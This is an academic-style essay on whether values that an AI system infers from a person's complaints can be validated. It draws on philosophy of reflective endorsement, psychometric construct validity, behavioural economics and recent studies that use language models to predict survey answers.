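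She should also see rival accounts. One might be "She wants to move up, and the late shifts are in her way." Another might be "Keeping the flat comes first this year, and she ranks family and advancement about equally." The tester has to write them all with equal care, or she may choose the one that sounds warmest. In Yao and colleagues' experiment with swapped rankings, the language model rated most of the altered rankings as consistent with the participants' answers, and a person who sees only one ranking may accept a wrong one just as easily.

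When she is asked matters because what is on her mind can affect her answer. Railton observes that people doubt their desires when they suspect that a few striking features have captured their attention. On the night of the missed match, she will think mostly about the match, and on payday she may think mostly about the rent. A tester could ask her once in a week of late shifts and again in a week of early ones. Getting the same answer twice would not prove that she is right, but it would make it less likely that her answer depended on that week's rota.

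Finally, she must be free to reject the line or reword it. A yes-or-no question would misreport an answer like "Only until she leaves school." Her freedom also depends on who will see her answer. If her employer runs the chatbot, she has a good reason not to write that promotion matters little to her. The assistant should answer her questions without arguing for its own account, or the test will partly measure how persuasive it is.

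### How much she can learn without changing

Theorists disagree about how much information to include. Murphy (1999) points out that Railton and the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick require full or perfect information, whereas Richard Brandt requires only established facts. The more information a theory includes, the harder it is to recognise the person who is supposed to be giving the advice.

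Murphy quotes David Sobel's 1994 objection that idealising people removes limits that shape how they value things. An ordinary evening with her daughter may matter to the woman partly because she doesn't know how many more there will be. An adviser who knew the number, and had already imagined each evening in full, might no longer care about them in the same way.

Full information may not even be coherent. To know what it is like never to have wanted a career, the woman would need a certain innocence about careers, which she would lose by learning what it is like to run the warehouse. She could perhaps have the experiences one after the other, but the first would affect how she experienced the second unless she forgot it, and then she could no longer compare them.

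Brandt used a test that sounds more practical. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who has been offered a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask whether he would prefer the job after cognitive psychotherapy, which for Brandt means confronting his desires repeatedly and vividly with the relevant facts. Brandt believes the answer will settle what the professor should want and choose. One can accept a prediction of what the professor would prefer after therapy and still ask why he should defer to that preference today. For the woman, the question is whether a preference she would acquire through such therapy belongs to her now.

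The endorsement test can avoid much of this by requiring less knowledge. Railton himself notes that we can often say definitely how a small change in belief would alter a desire. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would stop wanting to act on his craving. It would likewise help the woman to learn what hours supervisors work, whether the training will move to the evenings, and what the system inferred from her silence. She doesn't need to know every life she might lead, and these facts could correct her answer while leaving her recognisably the same person.

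Railton observes that merely thinking about one's preferences tends to affect the preferences one expresses, and he calls this a measurement problem. He doesn't think it justifies general scepticism, but he says it calls for a "perturbation theory", an account of how much measuring preferences disturbs them.

An experiment could help show how far the wording of an inferred value persuades people to accept it. Suppose a researcher shows half the workers their inferred values on Monday and asks on Sunday whether they accept them. The other half spend the week thinking about what matters to them and see the inferences only on Sunday. If 70% of the first group and 55% of the second accept them, a week with the inferences has raised acceptance by 15 points. Some of that increase may come from better understanding, because the first group had longer to examine the evidence. The 15 points are therefore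 an upper limit on the effect of the wording, but only if the extra time did not also help the first group spot mistakes, which would lower acceptance.

### Whether she knows her own motives

A different objection is that reflection won't help if people cannot see what moves them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and behaviour. When people explain themselves, they rely on common theories about what would plausibly cause such behaviour, and they can be right just because the theory happens to fit.

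The woman refuses an overtime shift and says she did it for her daughter, but she may have refused because her back hurt. "Mothers stay home for their children" is an explanation that comes easily to mind, and a week of thinking could make her more confident in it without making it any truer. Showing her the complaints helps a little, since she can check her explanation against what she wrote at the time, but the complaints contain her own explanations too.

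Supporters of the endorsement view have a good but limited reply. Nisbett and Wilson's argument is about the causes of behavior, while endorsement is partly a commitment. A mother can be wrong about why she stayed home on Thursday and still be the one who decides whether she wants her daughter to come first. Similarly, Frankfurt's unwilling addict could completely misunderstand the chemistry of his craving and still oppose it.

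The reply supports relying on her approval much better than it supports relying on her recognition. Valuing something means treating it as important, including in how she spends her attention and her evenings. She has no special authority over those facts, and her sister may well be a better witness to them. So her considered "no" counts more against a claim about what she wants to guide her than against a claim about what already does.

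### Which reflection counts

Frankfurt's theory faces a regress. The woman wants to stop wanting promotion, but she may also wish she didn't want to stop. The Pomona College notes raise the question of why one should stop at the second order, and Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, presses the difficulty about moving from one level to the next. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify decisively with a desire, after which higher levels raise no further question. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt wrote in later articles of identifying wholeheartedly with some elements of oneself and not others, and that his interest moved from owning one's desires towards an ideal of psychic health.

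Wholeheartedness describes how a complete endorsement feels, not where it came from. If the woman grew up hearing that decent mothers have no ambitions, she may put family first without any doubt. The Pomona College notes raise this worry about upbringing, and also the question of whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants. Her secret enquiries about the supervisor's post might reflect what she really wants better than her wish to be rid of the ambition does.

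More reflection could expose the influence of her upbringing, but the result depends on how she reflects. A week of talking to her sister, who gave up a career and regrets it, might lead her to a different answer than a week of looking through photographs of her daughter, even if she held no false beliefs in either case. The order in which she considers the same facts could also matter. Railton hopes that a long series of small corrections would lead to one settled set of desires, but he calls it "a big 'if'" that the order makes no difference. He also allows that the informed adviser might find several sets of wants equally good, which would leave the person with more than one best answer.

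Letting the woman choose the process of reflection is one way to keep the tester from choosing the result. Rosati's version of the engagement requirement has two tiers. The first requires that a person would care about something under ideal conditions. The second, which is the useful one here, requires that she would, in ordinary life, care about what she would want under those conditions. The woman might respect the conclusions she would reach after a week with the evidence and a talk with a working supervisor, but see no reason to respect those she would reach after a month of therapy. Her standards for reflection may also come from her upbringing, so this does not end the regress, but it does take the decision away from whoever wrote the notes.

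The tester should choose the reflection process before seeing any answers and, where possible, use more than one that the person would accept. If she endorses "family before advancement" after each process, her upbringing may still explain why, but the ranking at least doesn't depend on whom she talked to that week. If she endorses it after one process and rejects it after another, the tester has no grounds for keeping the more convenient answer and should record that the person is torn.

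## The case for requiring several tests

Suppose the woman accepts "family before advancement" after a week's thought, accepts it again after talking to a working supervisor, and then takes the supervisor's post. The system got her wrong if later choices are the standard, but right if reflective endorsement is. Psychologists who design tests instead treat a value as something nobody can observe directly, like anxiety, so they count her decision and her considered answer as evidence of the value without defining it by either.

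### When no criterion is good enough

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain the reasoning in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. An employer who picks workers by how well they move wooden blocks needs the test only to predict job performance, which is called predictive validity. A test of anxiety needs more than this, because no single behavior is the same as being anxious. It needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. Construct validity matters whenever no available criterion fully defines that quality.

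One of their examples concerns patients who count the dots in a test figure. A researcher tests whether this is a sign of compulsive rigidity by using a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. But the psychiatrist may have rated a patient as rigid partly for straightening a desk blotter, and counting dots could be just as good a sign. Similarly, taking a job and accepting a sentence about oneself are both signs of what a person values, and calling one the criterion doesn't make it the better sign.

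A test used to check a new method can also turn out to be less reliable than the method. People first judged temperature by touch, and thermometer readings roughly agreed with what they felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and fitted better with other facts, such as melting points, so nobody now uses touch to correct a thermometer. Researchers might likewise start by keeping only the inferred values that people accept, and later find that some kinds of inference deserve more trust than people's acceptance does.

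If the woman takes the post, the prediction has failed, and Cronbach and Meehl would consider three explanations. The line in the notes may be wrong. The theory connecting the value to the choice may be wrong, for instance because supervisors choose their own shifts, so the post gives her more evenings at home. Or the tester may have run the test badly, perhaps by counting an offer with a large pay rise when the prediction assumed about the same pay.

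A tester who can choose among three explanations could defend a bad inference indefinitely. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require new data for any revised interpretation. If the system now infers that she took the post for her daughter's sake, that inference has to yield a new prediction, such as that she will use her seniority to get early shifts.

They never set a pass mark, and they doubted that a single number could generally express construct validity. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) objects that it is still unclear which criteria a measure has to meet.

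### Reading a table of correlations

Campbell and Fiske (1959) made the requirements more definite in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. They also require that measures of different qualities not correlate too highly. To check both the agreement between methods and the distinction between qualities, a researcher has to measure at least two qualities by at least two methods.

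Suppose researchers score several hundred warehouse workers on how much they value family and advancement. Each worker gets scores from their chat log, from their choices over the next six months, and from how strongly they accept a sentence saying that the value matters to them. These invented correlations compare the log scores with the others:

| | Family, from the log | Advancement, from the log |
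|---|---|---|
| Family, from choices | 0.42 | −0.12 |
| Advancement, from choices | −0.13 | 0.39 |
| Family, as endorsed | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Advancement, as endorsed | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Campbell and Fiske first require correlations between measures of the same value to be clearly above zero, and all four are (0.42, 0.39, 0.32 and 0.34). They also require these correlations to be higher than those between different values measured by different methods. The logs and choices meet this second requirement easily, but the logs and endorsements do not, because family scores in the log correlate slightly more strongly with accepting the sentence about advancement (0.34) than with accepting the one about family (0.32).

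The third requirement is that the same-value correlations also exceed those between different values measured by the same method. Suppose acceptance of the two sentences correlates at 0.68, more than twice the 0.32 for family. The likely reason is that some workers agree with almost anything and also write longer chats, in which the system finds more of every value. A company that published only the 0.32 could claim that its workers endorse the values it infers.

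Finally, the values should relate to each other in the same way whatever the method. If family and advancement correlate at −0.15 in choices and 0.68 in endorsements, at least one method is distorting the relationship between them.

The agreement between logs and choices needs checking too, because Campbell and Fiske want the methods to be as independent as possible. A worker who can't cover the rent will complain about money and take extra shifts. If the researchers had also scored how much workers value money, the logs and choices could have agreed closely just because some workers were short of money.

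Most of the real tables that Campbell and Fiske collected were discouraging. In one study, officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership on 11 variables. Only one variable met the second requirement, with a correlation of 0.29, and none met the third. Results were better in a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days on 22 traits. Even for the four best traits, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at only 0.31 to 0.46. Correlations for inferred values may be no higher, so a modest correlation with endorsement would be fairly ordinary.

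### Judging people

The psychologist David Funder applied this reasoning to everyday judgments of personality. His textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton) treats such a judgment as a kind of test, subject to the usual checks. If the woman, her sister and her friends all call her conscientious, and she then arrives on time for months, the judgment is probably right, though never certain.

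Funder's 1995 model also helps to show where a judgment goes wrong. An accurate judgment needs behaviour that is relevant to the trait and available to the judge, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly. The woman's enquiries about the supervisor's post are relevant to advancement, but they were unavailable to the chatbot because she never mentioned them, so even a better language model would miss them. She did mention her complaint about late shifts, but the chatbot could misinterpret it.

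Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it looks. Funder's chapter describes a study he ran with Melinda Blackman in which judges watched between 5 and 30 minutes of video of a person in conversation. With longer videos, the judges' agreement with each other barely changed, from a correlation of 0.24 to 0.26, while their agreement with the person's self-description rose from 0.21 to 0.27. Funder attributes this to judges starting with the same stereotypes, which make them agree even when they are wrong. Several language models trained on similar text might agree for a similar reason.

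Judges also find values harder to rate than behaviour, and Funder considers self-reports more informative about traits that don't show outwardly. Both points favour giving the woman's own answer considerable weight. But her sister's view would be a useful further measure. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, argue that researchers neglect ratings by family, friends and even strangers, although these ratings can improve both explanation and prediction.

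### Choices that deserve less weight

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) also distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices, from normative preferences, which represent people's actual interests. They name five conditions under which the two are likely to differ: the person accepts a default instead of choosing, the problem is complex, the person has little experience with it, someone is marketing an option, or the costs and benefits arrive at different times.

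Defaults can strongly affect what people choose. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. Similarly, if the warehouse put everyone down for overtime unless they objected, the workers' later choices would reflect the default more than their values.

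Timing can reverse a choice even when the person understands it. In a numerical example from the same paper, an investment costs 4 and returns 6 one period later, and the person gives anything that isn't immediate half weight. Suppose the investment is a training course for the woman. When she considers it in advance, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future:

−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = 1

so she signs up. On the day, the cost is immediate:

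−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

so she stays at home. A tester who recorded the sign-up would conclude that she values advancement, and one who recorded her attendance would conclude that she doesn't.

Beshears and colleagues respond with six methods for identifying normative preferences, including active decisions, reported preferences and informed preferences. They say that none is ideal and that the methods complement each other. In structural estimation, for example, a researcher models the causes of behaviour, including mistakes, and then uses stated assumptions to decide which estimated preferences should count. The data can show that a person heavily discounts next week, but the researcher has to decide whether that discounting reflects the person's values or interferes with them.

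Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid that decision with a criterion that never overrules choice. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the woman refuses overtime in eight weeks and takes it in two, the criterion doesn't rank the options. They acknowledge that the criterion is "not universally discerning" but say it allows principled refinements.

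One refinement is to discard choices made under suspect conditions. If she took both shifts because she wrongly believed that her manager dismisses people who refuse, there is a good case for discarding those two choices, and the remaining eight all favour staying at home. The case is much weaker if she took the shifts because the rent was due, since she understood her situation. A tester who still discards the two choices is assuming that her real priorities are the ones she would have with more money.

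### Whether there is a true ranking underneath

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that correcting choices in this way assumes an inner rational agent, whose consistent preferences would be revealed if tiredness, fear and impatience were removed. But the woman might have no settled ranking of family and advancement even when she is rested, calm and patient.

Bernheim and Rangel's approach, proposed years before the objection, offers one way around it. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) contrasts the approach with proposals that infer hidden objectives from partly incoherent choices, and explains that their criterion requires no unverifiable assumptions about what those objectives are. However, the criterion often gives no ranking. A tester who then discards choices to get one has to explain why those choices are suspect, so the same objection applies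 again.

Another reply is that correcting a mistake takes much less than a complete inner ranking. If the woman learns that nobody loses their job for refusing and says that she would have stayed at home, she has corrected one choice by her own standards. This reply works well for false beliefs but less well for the training course, where she knows all the facts and her views on Monday and Friday conflict.

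The more radical position is that people may have no existing preference to recover. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic are closely associated with the idea that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. The woman might think mostly about her career when asked to choose between two jobs, and mostly about her daughter when asked how much extra pay she would want for each lost evening. If she had no ranking before she was asked, neither answer is a distorted report of one.

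Campbell and Fiske's convergence approach allows three explanations when two methods disagree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is "not a functional unity" and each method measures a separate tendency. A tester who assumes that a single value exists will never consider the third.

### Different values with different people

The values people express also depend on whom they are talking to. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied this using 79 chat logs that 18 participants supplied from conversations with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. A language model rated each conversation on each of the ten Schwartz values, from 1 (the opposite of the value) to 5 (a strong expression of it), or recorded no evidence. The system then averaged the ratings into a profile for each relationship, giving more weight to conversations that revealed more.

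The researchers first tested whether the profiles differed by relationship. They held back some conversations and had the system match each one to a relationship using only the conversation's value ratings. The system was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing. The ratings also roughly preserved Schwartz's circle, with an average correlation of 0.26 between neighbouring values and −0.17 between opposing ones. Campbell and Fiske's last requirement is for this kind of pattern.

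Before seeing any results, participants also answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement towards one person than another. Excluding neutral answers, their responses matched the direction of the system's result 71.2% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The questions covered only the largest differences the system had found for each participant. Koo and colleagues argue that for small differences, nobody could tell whether the system had detected something the participant had missed or was fitting noise.

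In interviews, participants explained the differences in various ways. One had led a group project and been an ordinary member of another, and in his messages he seemed to value power more and benevolence less in the project he led. Another said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. A third found some profiles "completely opposite" to his own answers, then read the conversations and decided he couldn't dispute the ratings. He may have learned something about himself, or the system's explanations may have persuaded him.

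Koo and colleagues conclude that whether or not a person's relationship profile matches their general questionnaire profile, the comparison would not show that one is more authentic. They measure what people express in a relationship and don't claim that it estimates an underlying value. On this view, the line in the woman's notes describes how she comes across to a chatbot at the end of a shift, and finding a different profile in her messages to her manager would not prove it wrong.

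But their results don't show that people lack underlying values. One participant scored high on achievement in a chat group devoted to finishing video games quickly, as he would have if his values were the same everywhere and only the topic had changed. The sample was also small and mostly young, with a median age of 19.5, and some participants withheld sensitive conversations. One participant suggested a compromise, in which the values that varied across her relationships described how she treats different people and the values that stayed the same described herself.

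### What would tell the views apart

Suppose the woman endorses "family before advancement" but keeps taking extra shifts and applying for promotion. Then the landlord freezes her rent, and her manager promises in writing that refusing shifts won't count against anyone. The views differ about what should happen next:

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Later choices decide | Her past choices predict her new ones, and her endorsement adds nothing |
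| Reflective endorsement decides | Her considered answer stays the same, and she regards the shifts that contradict it as mistakes |
| Several measures converge | With the pressure gone, her choices move towards her answer, and all the measures together predict better than any one |
| Preferences are partly constructed | The disagreement remains, and her answer changes with the wording, the options shown and who is asking |

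Experiments that let people revise their choices bear on the second prediction. The third and fourth differ most clearly on what happens when a tester removes a known source of error. If the measures then agree better, that would suggest they reflected the same value but were distorted in different ways. If they disagree as much as before, the tester may have overlooked another distortion. The case for construction is therefore stronger if changing only the form of the question reliably changes the answer.

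A worker who gives the same answer each time may still have constructed her preference when first asked and kept to it since. Researchers could check this by asking different groups of workers the first question in different forms. If the groups gave different rankings and each worker then kept to their own, the first question would have helped create the rankings that researchers found later. The result could also vary by value. Most workers may have decided how much their children matter to them long before anyone asks, but have no view on promotion until a post comes up.

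## Do values read from people's words and concerns predict what they do?

No published study appears to infer values from people's complaints and then check them against a record of what those people did. Some researchers have asked people to describe their values and then their week. Others have asked drinkers to list their concerns, then looked at how much they drank or whether they finished treatment. More recently, researchers have had language models predict how a person will answer further questions. The results give a rough idea of how strong a link to expect between inferred values and behaviour. They also suggest how easily researchers can report on "behaviour" without observing any.

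### Essays about values and about the past week

An early study, *Values in Words* (Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, 2015), relied on counting words. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 767 who passed attention checks. In random order, participants wrote about the values that guide their lives, wrote about everything they had done in the past seven days, and completed the 57-item Schwartz Value Survey. They spent at least six minutes on each writing task.

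The researchers then used software to group words that tended to occur in the same essays. The values essays produced 16 of these groups, or themes. One of them, Family Growth, includes "family", "child", "parent" and "raise". The essays about the past week produced 27 themes, such as Chores, Errands and Gaming. A participant's score on a theme is the percentage of their words that belong to it.

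Of the 27 behaviour themes, 14 correlated with at least one theme from the values essays, but only 6 correlated with at least one of the ten scores from the Schwartz questionnaire. Boyd and colleagues conclude that people's own words about their values predict everyday behaviour better than the questionnaire does.

However, they set a low threshold for a correlation. They counted a link whenever one score accounted for at least 1% of the variation in the other (R² ≥ 0.01), which is a correlation of at least 0.1 in either direction. In the invented example of 100 workers, the system predicted that ten would refuse overtime, and six of them did, a correlation of about 0.31. If the correlation had been 0.1, about 34% of the workers singled out would have refused, compared with 21% of the others. The best guess for every worker would still have been that they would take the overtime, so the chat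 logs would not have raised the match rate.

Links this small also occur by chance. Among 767 people, two unrelated scores will correlate at 0.1 or more, in one direction or the other, about 0.56% of the time. Boyd and colleagues compared 16 values themes with 27 behaviour themes, which makes 432 pairs, and 10 Schwartz scores with the same 27 themes, which makes 270. The number of links to expect from chance alone is therefore:

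values essays: 432 × 0.0056 ≈ 2.4

Schwartz survey: 270 × 0.0056 ≈ 1.5

The essays produced about 25 links to behaviour and the survey about 15, so chance cannot explain most of them. But the two methods found links at almost the same rate, in 5.8% of pairs for the essays and 5.6% for the survey. The essays covered more kinds of behaviour partly because they supplied more themes to test. The survey's links were also concentrated on a few behaviours. This is expected when values are arranged in a circle, because a behaviour that correlates positively with one value will often correlate negatively with the opposite value, producing two links.

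The essays had another advantage. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020), in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, point out that categories drawn from a particular set of texts will naturally explain more of the variation in those texts than categories from a general theory, but may not apply to other texts.

However, counting words is a crude way to infer values, and a better method might find stronger links to behavior. Boyd and colleagues print one participant's entire 84-word values essay. The participant scored 4.76% on the Work theme, more than four times the average, which amounts to four words. The words that match the theme's published examples are "work", "hard" and two uses of "best". The participant wrote "best" about trying to stay positive and about hoping for good things, so half of the Work score comes from words unrelated to work. A current language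 model would be unlikely to count those uses of "best" as being about work.

Reading the essays better would not fix the study's design, though. The instructions asked participants directly for their central values, whereas nobody asked the woman at the distribution centre about hers. The behaviour also came before the essays, so the themes "predict" it only in the statistical sense. And participants reported their own behaviour, in an essay written in the same session as the one about their values. Someone who likes writing about family will do so in both essays, even if they spent no more of the week with their family than anyone else. Boyd and colleagues also asked fixed questions about recent behaviour, and the answers corresponded very strongly to the behaviour essays. This suggests that participants described their week consistently, but the study still had only their own accounts of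 what they did.

### When the same text supplies both scores

Boyd and colleagues repeated the analysis on 130,828 Facebook users whose status updates totalled at least 200 words. They scored the updates on the 16 values themes from the first study and used the software to find new behaviour themes, including Sports, Eating and Cooking, and Religiosity. Again, the values themes correlated with many more of the behaviour themes than the Schwartz scores did, although only 1,260 of the users had completed the Schwartz survey.

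With so many users, a correlation of 0.1 will almost never arise by chance. But the values words and the behaviour words come from the same updates. A user who posts about a church service may write "God", which counts towards the Faith values theme, and "worship", which counts towards the Religiosity behaviour theme. The researchers removed words that appeared on both lists, but a single post can still raise both scores. The Schwartz scores come from a questionnaire, so a post can't raise them in this way, and the comparison therefore favours the updates.

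Some of the themes are also hard to call behaviour, such as Severe Weather, with words like "tornado" and "warning", and Celebrity Concerns. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that the themes cover what users were thinking about as well as what they were doing. Taking the values themes from one year's updates and the behaviour themes from the next year's would have put the values before the behaviour, but it would still have predicted only what people write.

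The term "predictive validity" can mislead in a similar way. Ponizovskiy and colleagues built their dictionary by having experts assign words to the ten Schwartz values, then kept the words that also tended to occur together in real texts. The final version has 1,068 words, and they tested it on writing by more than 180,000 people. The dictionary suits complaints quite well because it counts a word whether the writer uses it to praise or to object, so "danger" adds to a person's security score just as "safe" does. But it also assumes that people refer more often to what matters more to them, which can be wrong, as the woman's complaints about rent showed.

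Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested what they call predictive validity by comparing dictionary scores with each author's gender, age and political leaning. Women referred more to benevolence and less to power and achievement, as expected from surveys. Posts on Democratic-leaning blogs referred more to security and conformity than posts on Republican-leaning ones, the reverse of what surveys find. These comparisons help show what the dictionary measures, but they include no data on what people did after writing. Ponizovskiy and colleagues say that research linking values to direct records of behaviour "remains modest".

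### What drinkers' concerns predict

Research on alcohol comes closer, because it starts from people's concerns and some of it measures outcomes that other people can observe. The psychologist Eric Klinger used the term "current concern" for a person's state between committing to a goal and either reaching it or giving it up. This is broader than a complaint, since someone happily planning a wedding also has a current concern. Klinger and W. Miles Cox developed several questionnaires from the idea.

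*Evaluating Two Brief Motivational Interventions for Excessive-Drinking University Students* (2024) describes one of them, the Personal Concerns Inventory. Respondents choose areas of life where they have concerns, such as employment and finances. They briefly describe each concern and a goal that would resolve it, then rate the goal on ten scales, including commitment, importance, likelihood of success and expected joy. The woman might write that her landlord is raising the rent, give "stay in the flat" as her goal, and rate her commitment 9 out of 10 and her likelihood of success 3.

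Researchers use the ratings to calculate a person's motivational structure, meaning how the person pursues goals, whatever the goals are. If a neighbour with the same landlord also writes "stay in the flat" but rates his commitment 2, his concern has the same content as the woman's but his motivational structure is different. A colleague worried about a custody hearing might give exactly the woman's ratings, and would then have the same structure as her despite having a different concern. Value inference uses the content of people's concerns, so evidence that structure predicts behaviour doesn't support it.

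Most of the predictive power in this research seems to come from the pattern in how people rate their concerns. Cox, Schippers and colleagues (2002), in *Motivational structure and alcohol use of university students across four nations*, gave a similar questionnaire to 370 students in the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Norway and the United States. They found two patterns in the ratings: an adaptive one, with the elements people need to resolve their concerns in a satisfying way, and one marked by indifference to reaching goals. A more adaptive pattern was associated with less drinking, but only among students who had alcohol-related problems. The content of the students' concerns played no part in this result.

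Researchers can even score the ratings without knowing what the goals are. In *Differential Effects and Temporal Course of Attentional and Motivational Training* (2015), a study of excessive drinkers, participants could either name their goals or think of them privately before rating them. Participants who kept their goals private still gave a full set of ratings, but the researchers had no stated goals from which to infer their values.

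In an older study, the content of patients' concerns was related to whether they completed treatment. Klinger and Cox (1986), in *Motivational predictors of alcoholics' responses to inpatient treatment*, assessed the concerns of 60 inpatients soon after admission, a month later and at the end of treatment. Staff judged whether each patient had succeeded in completing the programme. Success was more common among patients who were drawn to the treatment, listed no concerns about avoiding alcohol, expected to reach their goals sooner, or came from smaller communities. The first two factors relate to the content of patients' concerns, and the third to their structure.

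Patients who talked about avoiding alcohol did worse. A system reading their interviews would probably have predicted the opposite, because they seem to value sobriety. Klinger and Cox connect their findings to the view that people recover when they have other goals to look forward to. The result also fits the earlier illustration, in which a complaint reflects both how much something matters and how far it falls short. Patients may talk about avoiding alcohol partly because they are finding it hard to avoid.

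This is weak evidence for inferring values. Klinger and Cox used a stepwise analysis, in which software selects the measures that best separate successes from failures. With only 60 patients, some of the measures it selected may not predict success in another hospital. Being drawn to the treatment is also very close in meaning to completing it, so it resembles an intention more than a value that applies across many situations. A comparable result at the distribution centre would be that workers who said they wanted the supervisor's post were more likely to accept it.

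In the same study, the structural measures were significantly stable over the first month, but the content of patients' goals and the feelings attached to them were not. This is another reason for caution when inferring values from a month of complaints. A month in hospital changes what people have to worry about, so the woman's concerns may be more stable than the patients' were, though a new rota could change hers too.

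### Whether agreement with a questionnaire would do instead

Records of behaviour are hard to get, so researchers often compare values inferred from people's writing with the same people's questionnaire answers. Ponizovskiy and colleagues did this for two groups. For the essays that Boyd and colleagues had collected, dictionary scores correlated significantly with questionnaire scores on seven of the ten values, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.31. For Facebook updates, six values correlated significantly, between 0.10 and 0.16. Power, conformity and security did not correlate significantly in either group. Security is the value behind most of the woman's worry about rent, so a high security score from her chat log might be a poor guide to how she would answer the questionnaire.

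Ponizovskiy and colleagues also checked whether the dictionary put each person's ten values in the right order. For Facebook users, the average correlation between the dictionary's order and the right one was 0.33. Much of that arose because most people rank values in roughly the same way, and correcting for this lowered it to 0.10. The researchers compare this with a 2014 study in which people close to the participants described the participants' values and scored much higher, at 0.66 after the same correction.

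Dictionary scores also change over time. Among 1,235 bloggers who posted in both 2003 and 2004, typically eight months apart, relative scores from the two years correlated at 0.32 on average, ranging from 0.16 for power to 0.63 for tradition. The bloggers' values may have changed, but their topics probably changed more. Either way, scores this unstable are a poor basis for predicting a decision most of a year away.

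Stories about a person's own life give even weaker agreement. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, applied the same dictionary in three studies. In the first, 106 students wrote about a positive experience and about a great challenge they had faced. The challenge story is fairly close to a concern. The average correlation with their questionnaires was 0.07. It was 0.12 in a second study of 152 people and 0.01 in a third, in which 150 people made up stories in response to ambiguous material.

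Achievement was also more prominent in the autobiographical stories than in the questionnaires. Fischer and colleagues suggest this is because memorable episodes often involve having to succeed by other people's standards.

A value inferred from someone's words may be correct even if it agrees poorly with their questionnaire answers. Psychologists have long asked people to make up stories about ambiguous pictures, and coded the stories for motives such as achievement. They call these implicit motives, and call the motives people report about themselves self-attributed motives. In 1989, David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger proposed that implicit motives guide what people do spontaneously over long periods, while self-attributed motives guide their deliberate responses to particular situations.

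If something similar is true of values, one job offer could be the wrong test of the line in the woman's notes. A value inferred from her complaints might predict how often she stays late without planning to over several years, while her own account of her values might better predict whether she accepts the supervisor's post. A tester would then need to decide in advance which kind of behaviour the inference is meant to predict, and record enough ordinary evenings to see a pattern.

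But complaints about real events differ from invented stories and may have more in common with self-reports. The 0.01 in Fischer and colleagues' third study could also mean either that the dictionary picked up motives people don't report or that it picked up nothing of interest. Comparing the dictionary with more questionnaires can't show which is true, but a record of what the writers did might.

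### What language models have predicted so far

Studies with language models have mostly swapped one kind of statement for another as the thing to predict. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, used answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey that covers subjects such as family, religion and trust. They turned the answers into sentences such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model read up to 200 of one person's sentences and then picked the ones that the same person would choose on 39 other questions. They tested this on 800 people, and these were the results in the simpler version of the task, with answers grouped into broad positions:

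| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, told only demographic facts | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| A small model trained on the survey | 74.7% |

The 200 statements clearly helped GPT-4o, raising its score by almost nine percentage points. But giving everyone the most common answer would have scored slightly higher. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the 63.5% is probably out of date, though newer scores still need to be compared with simple baselines. A method that looked up people who had given similar answers, without inferring anyone's values, came within one point of the best trained model. A high score on this task therefore doesn't show that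 a method has worked out what someone values.

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report better results from a much larger project in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They trained a model called Chiron on questionnaire answers, personal writing, online posts and data from experiments. One part of the training taught it to estimate 109 psychological qualities, including the Schwartz values, and another taught it to predict what individuals would answer or choose. Its estimates of nine qualities had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's self-reports, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for leading general-purpose models. Across 29 areas of what the researchers call behaviour, its predictions were right 50.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for the general-purpose models.

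These are sizeable gains, and Chiron also did better on people and questionnaires that were not in its training data. But most of the "behaviour" consists of answers the researchers held back from the same questionnaire. In one example, the model predicts how justifiable a person finds cheating on taxes from their attitudes to family and work, but someone who calls it never justifiable may still cheat. In another, the model uses a user's tweets to pick the mental health condition associated with that user. For blogs, it uses some of a writer's habits to fill in one that the researchers removed, such as what the writer likes to do at weekends. None of these examples tests a choice that someone made after the model had inferred their values.

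Held-back answers are also easier to predict than later choices would be. The person gave them at about the same time as the answers the model reads, in the same format, and with the same habits of answering, such as a tendency to agree. The woman could say that family is very important to her and that she would never miss a school match for work. A model that predicted the second statement from the first would be scored as correct even if she then missed the next match for work.

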